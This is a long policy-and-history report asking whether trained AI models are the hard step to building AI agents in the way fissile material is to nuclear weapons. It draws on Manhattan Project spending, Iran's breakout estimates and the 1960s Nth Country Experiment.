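# Fissile material as the hardest step to a nuclear weapon, and whether trained AI models play the same role

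## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction and in practice is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state must also design, build and find a way to deliver the weapon, but specialists usually treat obtaining the material as the hard part. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing it the most difficult step. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a research institute in Washington, described obtaining it as the major technical barrier and thought most states could already draw the blueprint of an early atomic bomb.

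Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether trained AI models play the same role as fissile material. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, takes a lot of money and many specialised chips. Turning the finished model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, seems to take only ordinary software. On this view, the trained model corresponds to the fissile material, and the software corresponds to the easy step of designing the weapon.

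Comparing trained models to fissile material is an unusual version of a common analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. Where those works draw on fissile material controls, they mostly treat chips as the equivalent of the material. Critics of nuclear analogies in general object that AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful where it fails, since learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, but only if the comparison is specific enough for us to identify where it fails.

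### From uranium to a weapon

Natural uranium contains only a little uranium-235, the variety that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising that share. Reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons typically use about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The other route to fissile material uses a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium that the operator then separates from the used fuel.

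Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to the effort involved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel, at 5 percent, is slow and expensive, while going from there to 90 percent is comparatively quick. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built for fuel could start producing weapons material within days, and that one large enough to supply a single commercial reactor could produce enough for dozens of weapons a year.

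A state that has the material must still complete the design step (working out a nuclear explosive on paper), then fabrication, then delivery by aircraft or missile. Policy writers often call this remaining work "weaponization", but they use the word in different ways. The Carnegie Endowment reserves it for assembling the finished parts into something deliverable, while the Congressional Research Service uses it for every step to a weapon except producing the material.

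The looseness matters because "design is easy" and "everything after the material is easy" are different claims. In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964–67, three newly qualified physicists produced a credible design from open literature, and the Carnegie Endowment mentions American college students who did something similar. It adds that a reliable weapon acceptable to a military would also take a technical team with special facilities and funding.

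### From chips to an agent

The AI chain starts with chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. They use these chips for pre-training, the first and historically most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, to improve the predictions. The final weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy.

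Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves, for instance by having it imitate good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In agentic training, a kind of post-training that matters a good deal here, developers reward the model for using tools to complete tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program.

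The weights do nothing by themselves. Another program has to load them, pass in text and collect the output. If a person reads each answer and decides what to do next, the model is a tool. To get an agent, a programmer adds a scaffold (also called a harness), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the output signals that the task is finished or someone stops the loop.

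Deployment is the last link. An operator needs chips to run the model and has to decide whether the agent can reach accounts, money or other people's computers. An agent that can reach none of these can do very little, however capable its model is.

Some developers can start partway through this chain by using models that others have trained. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Other developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so customers see only the outputs. A rival may still be able to copy some of the original's abilities by training its own model on those outputs, a method known as distillation.

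### What "long pole" means

Nuclear analysts call fissile material the "long pole", or the "long pole in the tent", a phrase from project planning. Raymond Chen (2008), in *Microspeak*, a blog post on Microsoft jargon, defines it as the part of a project that lies on the critical path because of its length. The columnist William Safire (2008), in *A hot metaphor emerges*, found a second sense, the pole that carries most of the weight. In this report, the long pole is the part of a project that is hardest or slowest and so determines when the whole project is finished.

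Iran shows how the idea works and how it can mislead. "Breakout" usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers limited enrichment so that breakout would take at least a year. US intelligence agencies estimated that the rest of the work on a weapon would also take about a year and assumed that Iran could do both at once, so a weapon was about a year away. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials estimated in spring 2022 that breakout would take as little as one week and that the remaining work would still take about a year.

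Breakout time had collapsed, but on these estimates a weapon was still about a year away, hardly sooner than before, because weaponization was now the longest step. Al-Monitor (2022), a news site on the Middle East, noted at the time that analysts usually think of the material as the long pole, meaning the step that takes longest, but that for Iran it had become the shortest. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies Iran's programme, likewise judged that the material step was essentially complete and that weaponization needed more work. None of these estimates is solid. In March 2023 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of "several months" to an actual weapon without explaining his assumptions. But they're enough to show that which step takes longest depends on what a country already has.

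"Fissile material is the long pole" is a claim about a state starting from nothing, and even then it combines three things that don't always occur together.

One reason the material may be the hardest step is that producing it takes most of the money, people and plant. But something expensive to produce isn't necessarily hard to get from someone who has already made it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* lists theft beside production as a way to obtain fissile material, and a successful thief avoids the expense of production. The difference between making and obtaining is larger for anything that exists as a file. A feature film may cost a fortune to make and almost nothing to copy.

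Another is knowledge, where the long pole is the step that outsiders cannot carry out from public information. The obstacle is often tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and from one another and never fully write down. The gas centrifuge is an example. Two scientists proposed separating isotopes this way in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first made it work, with chlorine, in 1934. Wood and colleagues recount that it still failed as a source of uranium for the American wartime bomb programme because the machines were mechanically unreliable. The Soviet Union solved the problem after the war with the help of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner. When he was freed in 1956, American officials persuaded him to come to Virginia and repeat the work there. The Americans had known the principle for decades, but they needed someone who had helped solve the problem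 in practice.

In the remaining sense, control, the long pole is the step that somebody can withhold from others. Fissile material is a physical substance that inspectors can count and guards can lock up. Bomb design has largely stopped being controllable. According to a statement from a 1996 congressional hearing, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, knowledge of design had spread too widely for secrecy to give adequate protection, which made guarding the material in the former Soviet Union all the more important. Control over the material also has weaknesses. Wood and colleagues warn that a centrifuge plant can be hard to detect because it uses little electricity, leaks very little gas and can fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

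A step can qualify in one of these senses but not in another. For example, an AI model might cost far more than everything built around it, yet be impossible to withhold once its weights are public.

### Why the remaining distance matters

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA) opened for signature in 1968. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or acquire them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards on their nuclear material, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. No article forbids enrichment, so a state can own a plant capable of making weapons material without breaking the treaty, provided it declares the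 plant and lets inspectors in.

Whether such a treaty works depends heavily on how far the lawful position is from the forbidden one. Safeguards deter diversion through the prospect of detection early enough for other governments to respond, as Wood and colleagues explain, but do not physically stop it. This deterrence works only if the diversion takes longer than the response. A former official said that American negotiators in 2015 sought a breakout time of one year to leave time for an international reaction. Article X of the treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice, which is longer than any official estimate of Iran's breakout time from 2022 to mid-2025.

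Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, thought this was a general problem. In *Tackling the Nuclear Dilemma*, an interview with the Arms Control Association, he said that a country with fissile material readily at hand is "right on the edge" of being a nuclear-weapon state. In Dawn's *UN nuclear chief pushes sea change*, he warned that within two decades there could be 20 or 30 "virtual nuclear-weapons states", countries that could have a weapon within months. He also wanted tighter, possibly international, control of uranium and plutonium technology. Scholars call being this close to a weapon nuclear latency.

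The Congressional Research Service cautions that breakout time was a convenient, unclassified stand-in for Iran's capabilities, and that officials liked it partly because it helped them win support for the agreement. It covered only one route, because it assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, and the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones.

The dispute is ongoing. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. Nearly three months into the war, the US energy secretary still said Iran was a small number of weeks from weapons-grade uranium and that weaponization would take months more, according to a Carnegie Endowment news digest. Around the same time, a review conference of the nonproliferation treaty's 191 parties ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so, according to the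 Associated Press's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

A law could permit AI tools and ban AI agents. A company could then lawfully hold a frontier model and use it to answer questions, translate documents or suggest code, as long as a person decided on each next step. But any employee able to run the same model in a loop with some tools could turn it into an agent, and an inspector who compared the weights before and after would find no difference. Like the treaty, such a law would depend on how hard it is to get from what it allows to what it forbids.

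### The argument under test

For the sake of the argument, take the agent as the counterpart of the weapon. The comparison then amounts to this:

1. The trained model is the hard part of an agent.
2. The scaffold is easy to build, and the knowledge needed to build it is public.
3. So whoever holds a permitted model is close to having the forbidden agent.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. "Hard part" compares one step with the others, while "close" describes how much work is left. Someone who holds the model has already completed the first step, however hard it was. They are close if the remaining work takes a week, but not if it takes a year, even if training the model would have taken ten. Iran was in roughly that position with its uranium in 2022. The first premise determines who else is close. If models are hard to make and to obtain, the conclusion applies to a few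 companies and governments. If they are easy to obtain, it applies to nearly everyone, and a rule aimed at holders of models is no longer effective.

The word "holds" also needs defining. A customer who uses a model over the internet can build a scaffold around it, but the company that runs the model can refuse requests or close the account. The company can't do either to someone who has the weights on their own machines. The nuclear comparison fits this second person far better, because the customer is like a country that buys electricity from its neighbour's reactor and has no fissile material.

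The argument also leaves out agentic training. Its second premise is that a tool needs only a scaffold to become an agent, but a model that has never practised long tasks with tools may perform badly in any scaffold until it is trained further. In that case a permitted model could resemble reactor fuel more than weapons material, because much of the work would be done and the same equipment could do the rest, but a further stage of processing would remain. Whether the holder is close to having an agent would then depend on how long that stage takes and whether outsiders could manage it.

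## What bomb programmes spent on material and on design

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had to pay for both material and design from scratch, and records of its spending at each site survive. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the bombs. The rounded figures below cover spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, D.C., took them from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

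| Site | What the money bought | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium | 1,188.4 | 62.9% |
| Hanford | Plutonium | 390.1 | 20.6% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design, final parts and testing | 74.1 | 3.9% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, other research, overheads, heavy water | 237.1 | 12.5% |
| Total | | 1,889.6 | 100% |

The two production sites took about 84 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, and Los Alamos took about 4 percent. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He argues that Germany failed because it never came close to an industrial programme, although its scientists were not too far behind in their understanding.

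### How far to trust 21 to 1

Some of the spending could be classified differently. The Oak Ridge total includes $156 million for headquarters and shared utilities and $27 million for a research laboratory. Without them, the production sites' share falls to 74 percent and the ratio to 19 to 1, though this probably removes too much, since the enrichment plants could not have run without utilities. "Everything else" also includes $103 million of raw materials, most of it uranium, and $27 million for plants making heavy water, a reserve material for reactors. Counting those as spending on material raises its share to 90 percent. If the project's entire $70 million for general research were counted as design, the ratio would still be 11 to 1.

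The United States also paid for several production routes at once, because nobody knew which would work. According to an early postwar assessment in the nuclear document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, another country could match American production for less than half the cost, mainly by choosing one process. If spending on Los Alamos stayed the same, the ratio of material to design spending would then be about 10 to 1. The assessment looks optimistic, though. It assumed the country would work only from the Smyth Report, the US government's published account of the project, and Wellerstein points out that official accounts left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants, which he considers the hard part.

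Not all of the duplication was waste. Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an encyclopedia article, that the three enrichment methods at Oak Ridge began as rivals. When engineers had trouble reaching the enrichment they needed, they ran the three in sequence, each plant feeding the next. Leaving out Oak Ridge removes the duplication, and Hanford alone still cost about five times as much as Los Alamos, even though the Los Alamos figure covers work on both kinds of bomb.

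Another problem is that most of the money went on factories. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on what Hewlett and Anderson call "plant" and the rest on "operations". They don't define either term, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs and "operations" means day-to-day running. On operations alone, the production sites outspent Los Alamos by about 10 to 1. So the headline ratio reflects the cost of founding an industry that could go on making bombs. Brookings divides the wartime bill by the four bombs it counts and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, but a fifth bomb would have cost far less.

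Finally, the accounts leave out delivery. Brookings excludes the modification of 46 B-29 bombers and the training of their crews, which cost less than a tenth as much as Los Alamos. But the B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, according to Wellerstein, more than the whole Manhattan Project. The United States wanted the bomber anyway, so it makes sense not to count it as a cost of the atomic bomb. A country without a suitable aircraft or missile would have to add one to its budget, and material might then no longer be the largest item.

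### Who did the work

The workforce was just as lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses an internal postwar report to put peak employment at 125,310, in the summer of 1944. Because turnover was high, contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Assuming turnover of 17 percent a month, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb up to August 1945. Los Alamos ended the war with just over 2,500 people, equal to about 2 percent of the project's peak employment.

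The people in these headcounts weren't interchangeable. Many of the operators at Oak Ridge watched indicators and turned dials without knowing what they were producing. Los Alamos had perhaps the greatest concentration of eminent scientists that had ever worked on one project, but it still didn't have enough. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*, part of an online official history, lists continuing shortages of staff, particularly physicists, among the laboratory's main problems in late 1944. James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific administrators, responded by sending Los Alamos every scientist that Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory could spare. A bigger budget wouldn't have produced more experienced physicists in time, which is one reason design could be difficult while taking 4 percent of the money.

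### A budget for a small country

The Manhattan Project was a rushed programme by a very rich country, so it may be a poor guide to what a bomb would cost anyone else. In an appendix to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), C. R. Henry estimated what a country would need for a much smaller programme, one making five to ten weapons a year to the three physicists' design.

Henry estimated that a reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. These figures were rough. A 1964 study he cited gave $30–45 million for a much smaller reactor and $95–135 million for one twice the size. He called plutonium production the "major expense" of the weapon and expected it to be the "pacing process", the one that sets the speed of the rest. The weapon factory would therefore usually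 work only one shift a day.

The appendix also gave the cost of the weapon laboratory and factory, which would allow a ratio like the one for 1945, but government reviewers removed those figures before releasing the report. They also removed a conclusion that Frank had drawn in his preface from comparing the two sets of costs. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, could give only the plutonium figures in its summary.

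The one useful number that survives is Henry's estimate that the weapon factory would need about 400 operating and technical staff. That is close to the "several hundred" at the plutonium plants, a far more even split than in the Manhattan Project. These staff would make weapons rather than design them, and the design had taken three person-years. Henry also made favourable assumptions. He placed the factory inside an existing munitions site, gave it the cheapest workable buildings, and assumed the country would buy whatever it could on the world market. His estimate is therefore good evidence that design took few resources, but weaker evidence that all the work after producing the material did.

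### What was ready last in 1945

Producing the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was both the most expensive step and the last to finish, though the two need not coincide. Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945 and was confident enough to skip a full test. By the beginning of May the bomb was complete except for its uranium, according to the encyclopedia article *Little Boy*. The last uranium part was not ready until 24 July, nearly twelve weeks later. The Department of Energy records that aircraft brought the final parts to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers flew, on the night of 28–29 July, and that the bomb was ready for use as early as 1 August.

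The uranium was so scarce that small additions to supply mattered. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy's Role in the Development and Employment of the Atomic Bomb* reports that one of the three enrichment plants, which did only the first and smallest stage of the enrichment, was later credited with shortening the war by eight days. It cost $16 million, far less than either of the other two.

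The plutonium bomb, first tested in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki in August, also posed a difficult design problem. In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in the relatively simple design it had planned. The alternative, implosion, required explosives engineering with almost no precedent, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised the whole laboratory around it. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, an official history, says that Hanford's plutonium would not be used unless the laboratory could perfect implosion. The Hanford plant cost $390 million, and Los Alamos cost a fifth as much.

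The uranium bomb's schedule was also easier to predict than the implosion bomb's. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could forecast his factories' output a year ahead, but not when physicists would solve a problem that nobody had solved before. According to a Department of Energy summary, in August 1944 he gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable, promising a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The uranium date held almost exactly, but the implosion date slipped. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, from April 1945, Groves reported that "scientific difficulties" had ended his hopes of an implosion bomb in late spring.

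Design problems threatened to make the plutonium useless, but the design and the plutonium were ready at more or less the same time, by the summer of 1945. Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944 but reached full production power only in February 1945, according to the National Park Service. The Department of Energy dates approval of the implosion design to March and the arrival of plutonium in quantity to May. The first test followed on 16 July. Even a perfect design could hardly have produced a bomb before the plutonium arrived, so design problems delayed the test by about two and a half months at most, and probably by less.

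Design and material could also partly substitute for each other. Groves told the Secretary of War that the implosion bomb would need more material because of unsolved difficulties. After the July test succeeded, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium meant for Hiroshima into several implosion bombs. Wellerstein, who recounts this in a reply to a reader, says Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb delivered as fast as possible. Better design would have produced more bombs from the scarce uranium, but the cost accounts don't include that benefit.

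Once both designs worked, the speed of production determined how soon more bombs were ready. Groves (1945) told the chief of staff on 10 August that the next implosion bomb, which had been due after 24 August, would be ready after 17 or 18 August, partly because his staff had gained four days "in manufacture". According to a July draft order published by the National Security Archive, about three more bombs were expected in September and possibly seven in December. Los Alamos did not have to solve implosion again, but it needed more plutonium or uranium for each additional bomb.

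### When the work is already done

Both budgets count the whole cost of the material as part of the cost of the bomb. A country with a civil nuclear industry may have paid much of that cost for other reasons. Henry warned, about his $60 million, that the real cost of the plutonium to the weapon programme could vary widely because a country might also want electricity from the reactor.

By a rough estimate, a civil programme that makes reactor fuel has already done about four-fifths of the work of enriching uranium for weapons. NPEC (2004), a Washington group that studies nonproliferation policy, estimated that a state able to enrich uranium would need only one-fifth of the effort to make weapons material if it started from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. Iran Times gives the same share, but bases it on the number of unwanted atoms removed, which only approximates the work involved.

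The four-fifths figure measures enrichment work, not money or time. The Manhattan Project spent most of its uranium budget on building plants, and a state still needs a plant to do the last fifth of the work. A country that enriches its own fuel already has one, but a country that buys its fuel abroad has no means of enriching it further.

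## The Nth Country Experiment and what it left out

The budget for a small country assumed a design that took three person-years to produce in the Nth Country Experiment. The experiment began in May 1964 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. The laboratory wanted to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about such weapons could produce a credible design from published sources.

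The name came from intelligence analysts, who in the 1950s had asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France became the fourth with a test in early 1960. According to the National Security Archive, analysts then began to speak of an "Nth country problem", since nobody could tell how many more would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

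A country that wants a few bombs has to make the fissile material and design the weapon. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory chose to ignore the problem of making the material, along with the politics of the test-ban and nonproliferation treaties. It also excluded engineering and fabrication. The experiment therefore measured how hard design is when somebody else has taken care of every other step. Because the physicists began by assuming that their imaginary country already had plutonium, they couldn't have shown that access to plutonium and uranium was the limiting factor. A recent popular account, Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), nevertheless credits them with showing this.

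### Three physicists and six rules

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had received doctorates in experimental physics in 1964. Their fields were radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium, which were not closely related to weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one, from a professor who had been at Los Alamos and spent part of an hour reminiscing about it. When Selden applied to Livermore, he tried hard to show that he knew something about the subject, and he was puzzled that his interviewer didn't seem to mind how little he knew.

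Popular accounts often call the three men students. Nautilus does, and so does *How two students built an A-bomb* (Burkeman, 2003), the Guardian article that made the story famous. The mistake goes back to the laboratory. The preface to Frank's 1967 summary calls Dobson and Pipkorn, who were postdoctoral researchers, "post-graduate students", although the biographies at the back of the same report show that both already had doctorates.

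Both articles also present the experiment as a Pentagon project. Burr (2003) corrected the Guardian a week after its article appeared, in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*. Livermore belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and civilian scientists managed it. The army's main connection was Selden, an officer assigned to the laboratory.

A. J. Hudgins, the physicists' only contact at the laboratory, gave them six rules in a memorandum at the start:

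1. The goal was an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", yield being the energy that an explosion releases. The memorandum gave no figure. It said only that a small number of the weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.
2. A committee of laboratory staff would monitor the work, and all communication about its substance had to be in writing. The physicists had to avoid classified information.
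3. They could use any unclassified source they could find, but had to record where each piece of information came from.
4. They could ask for help with computing, literature searches and other routine work, provided that each request was specific.
5. They had to treat their own notes as secret. American law classifies information about weapon design whoever produces it, so the three men needed security clearances for their own ideas.
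6. They should assume that any material could be made into any shape.

The committee stood in for the engineers and experimenters a real country would employ. When the physicists wanted to test part of their design, they described the test on paper and received an answer days later. Burkeman reports that they never knew whether an answer came from a real test or a calculation. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated these exchanges, wanted everything in writing because a raised eyebrow could have told the physicists they were on the right track. The committee also volunteered nothing. Frank compared it to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't tell the tourist asking that he is driving the wrong way.

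It was hard to keep the three physicists from learning about weapons while they worked inside a weapons laboratory. They listed the buildings they had entered and the conversations that might have given something away. Dobson walked away from a colleague who had started to tell him about thermonuclear weapons. Selden recorded that an odd paperweight had set them guessing, probably only because they had found it in that building. They reported that they had learned nothing useful from the laboratory's open days or a public lecture on its weapons. Government reviewers have removed parts of the list, so outsiders can't fully check it, but the precautions look serious.

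### Two and a half years, mostly part-time

The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, after a little over two and a half years, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. Accounts that give the length as "three years" tend to confuse the calendar time with the total effort. That effort was three person-years, a third of what three people would have put in working full-time for three years.

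Dobson and Pipkorn had agreed to work half-time, but by the group's own accounting Dobson spent only about a quarter of his time on the project until the end of 1965. Pipkorn then left for other work at the laboratory. Only Selden worked on the design full-time. A good deal of the effort went into documentation, though accounts differ on how much. Dobson and colleagues attributed almost half of the three person-years to the final report and other documentation. In 1966 the designers had estimated that writing the report took only about half a person-year, and said that it had improved their understanding. On these figures, the physics took between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

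When the designers wrote up their work, they saw that it had gone through three stages. In the first they learned the basic concepts, which a policy study had already published in 1960. By December 1965 they had a complete numerical design. They had also begun some calculations that they expected to finish in a month or two. These led to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", and the final stage took all of 1966. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long it would take.

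That slip is relevant to the claim that the design is "in the open literature". According to the designers, published explanations of how a bomb works could take a reader as far as the first stage, but everything after that took calculation. A group that stopped at the end of 1965 would have believed it was nearly finished, because it didn't yet understand enough to see what needed changing.

The three men lost time to several problems that a real programme wouldn't have. They worked separately at first and duplicated some effort, and they worked hardest just before the committee inspected their notebooks. They knew senior weapons designers were answering their questions, so they put off some requests and never made others, for fear of looking foolish. Later they spent a lot of time wording questions so that nobody could misunderstand them. They also lacked what Frank called the "vital feedback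 process" of explaining and defending their work to a wider group of colleagues.

They also chose to design an implosion bomb, the type used on Nagasaki, although they believed they could have submitted a design of the simpler Hiroshima type much sooner. One of their reasons was that implosion was a more "challenging and hence appealing problem". F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the result, called this a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a government might be more interested in quick results.

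The participants also had help that made the task easier. A large computer laboratory ran calculations for them, though it gave them only the results and not the programs. When they posed a clear question about an experiment, a committee of working weapons designers could answer it accurately, whereas a new programme would have to run the experiment itself, perhaps badly. It's hard to say whether this help mattered more than the handicaps, so three person-years is a rough figure for this design under these conditions, and it could be too high or too low as an estimate for designs in general.

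### What the laboratory made of the design

The test took place only on paper, and nobody built the device. There were five nuclear powers in April 1967, and the committee celebrated the hypothetical sixth with a small party and a home-made cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The 1967 summary gives 10 April as the formal end of the experiment, but the 1969 report gives September 1968, when laboratory staff discussed the work with Dobson and Selden without holding anything back. Between those dates, the two men toured government agencies and laboratories, including the CIA and the State Department, and presented their design in the style of a television news programme.

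Most people who call the experiment a success rely on a remark Frank made at the end of the tour. Dobson told Burkeman that he and Selden didn't know how they had done until Frank took them aside after a last presentation at Livermore. Frank said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

This evidence is thin, because it is one man's memory of a remark made 35 years earlier. "The same order of magnitude" could also describe an explosion several times smaller than the one at Hiroshima. The story doesn't quite fit the documents either, since both laboratory reports state that the designers had received the results of the hypothetical test before the briefings started. Those results may have been part of the exercise, in which case Frank was giving them the laboratory's real opinion for the first time, but the documents released so far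 don't settle this.

The published review is less favorable than the anecdote. Eby and Germain ran calculations with Livermore programs that the three physicists had never had, and the results disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. They judged that confidence in the expected yield "is unwarranted" and called for more conservative predictions. The comparison is harder to follow because they based part of the review on an earlier version of the final design, and the physicists changed their yield prediction in February 1967. Censors have removed the numbers, so readers can't tell how large the disagreement was or whether Livermore expected a larger or smaller explosion.

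Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, read these surviving fragments as doubt about whether the device would work as its designers expected. He found nothing in the 1967 summary suggesting that anyone else shared their confidence. He had what he called a hunch that the yield would have been small. He concluded that citing the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design was unwarranted and possibly misleading.

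Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken that conclusion somewhat. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department notice sent to officials in the same period included the statement that three physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". The notice isn't independent evidence, because its author had already attended a briefing. But it's now clear that the laboratory itself counted the experiment as a success and wasn't just being kind to two young men at the end of a tour. Livermore most likely expected a substantial nuclear explosion, though not the one that the designers had predicted.

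Even so, Livermore was in a much better position to make that judgement than the imaginary country would have been. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers are confident because they adjusted their calculations against the results of thousands of nuclear tests. The three physicists believed their design was credible without a test, but the reviewers objected that the physicists lacked good grounds for being so sure of the yield. A government with only the physicists' report would have had to trust it or make enough fissile material to test the design.

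The physicists were less confident about thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful. They wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing", but added that they understood the subject about as well as they had understood the simpler bomb in the first part of the experiment, and that further study might change their minds. They never did that study, so the experiment's result applies to one kind of first-generation bomb.

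### What the conditions left out

Rule six matters most for the claim that everything after the material is easy. Hudgins explained that he wanted to remove "fabrication and procurement problems" from the experiment, so the physicists were told not to worry about them. That was a sensible way to isolate the design, but it meant that nobody checked whether a small country could buy or make what the design called for. Selden told Burkeman that the final document was so precise that "Joe's Machine Shop downtown" could have made the device. He may have been right that the instructions were complete, but the experiment never had a machinist try to follow them.

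The choice of physicists also matters. During the briefings somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and Frank's answer suggested not. Livermore was selective in hiring physicists and even more so with postdoctoral researchers, whom it chose for their ability to do independent research. He placed all three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. That standard would rule out an amateur with access to a library, but it's no great obstacle for a government, which needs only a handful of such people.

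The experiment also had only one group, so its success showed that the task was possible but not how many such groups would fail. A failure would have been hard to interpret, since the laboratory could have blamed the part-time work, the written questions or the particular people. The 1969 report includes a question to Frank about what he would have done if the experiment had not succeeded, but his answer doesn't appear in the released version.

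Another difficulty is that the Department of Energy has withheld every title on the physicists' list of the publications they used, along with their discussion of what each one gave them. The Archive, which has spent decades asking for these documents, finds it hard to fault the decision to protect design information. But without the titles and discussion, historians cannot separate what the physicists read from what they worked out. The physicists named a large published literature as one of their two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. That literature had grown since 1945, partly because President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme spread knowledge of civilian nuclear technology around the world.

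Their other advantage was knowing that a bomb was possible. General Groves testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and that physicists around the world learned more from this than they could have from anything else. The experiment was realistic in this respect because, as Burr observes, every government that has wanted a bomb since August 1945 has also known that one was possible.

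### The objection from tacit knowledge

Frank opened his briefings by saying that after the war, many people had believed in some secret of the atomic bomb that one country could pass to another on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be at least as important and much harder to transfer.

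MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) built a larger argument on the same doubt in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, the people who practise it hold knowledge that documents don't contain. If they stopped work and died without training successors, later generations would have to reinvent the bomb, even with the documents. In that qualified sense, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented.

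In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi cite designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who were emphatic that computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgement. The article puts the number of fully experienced American designers at a few dozen. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 essay in a CIA journal, Dennis adds that the laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

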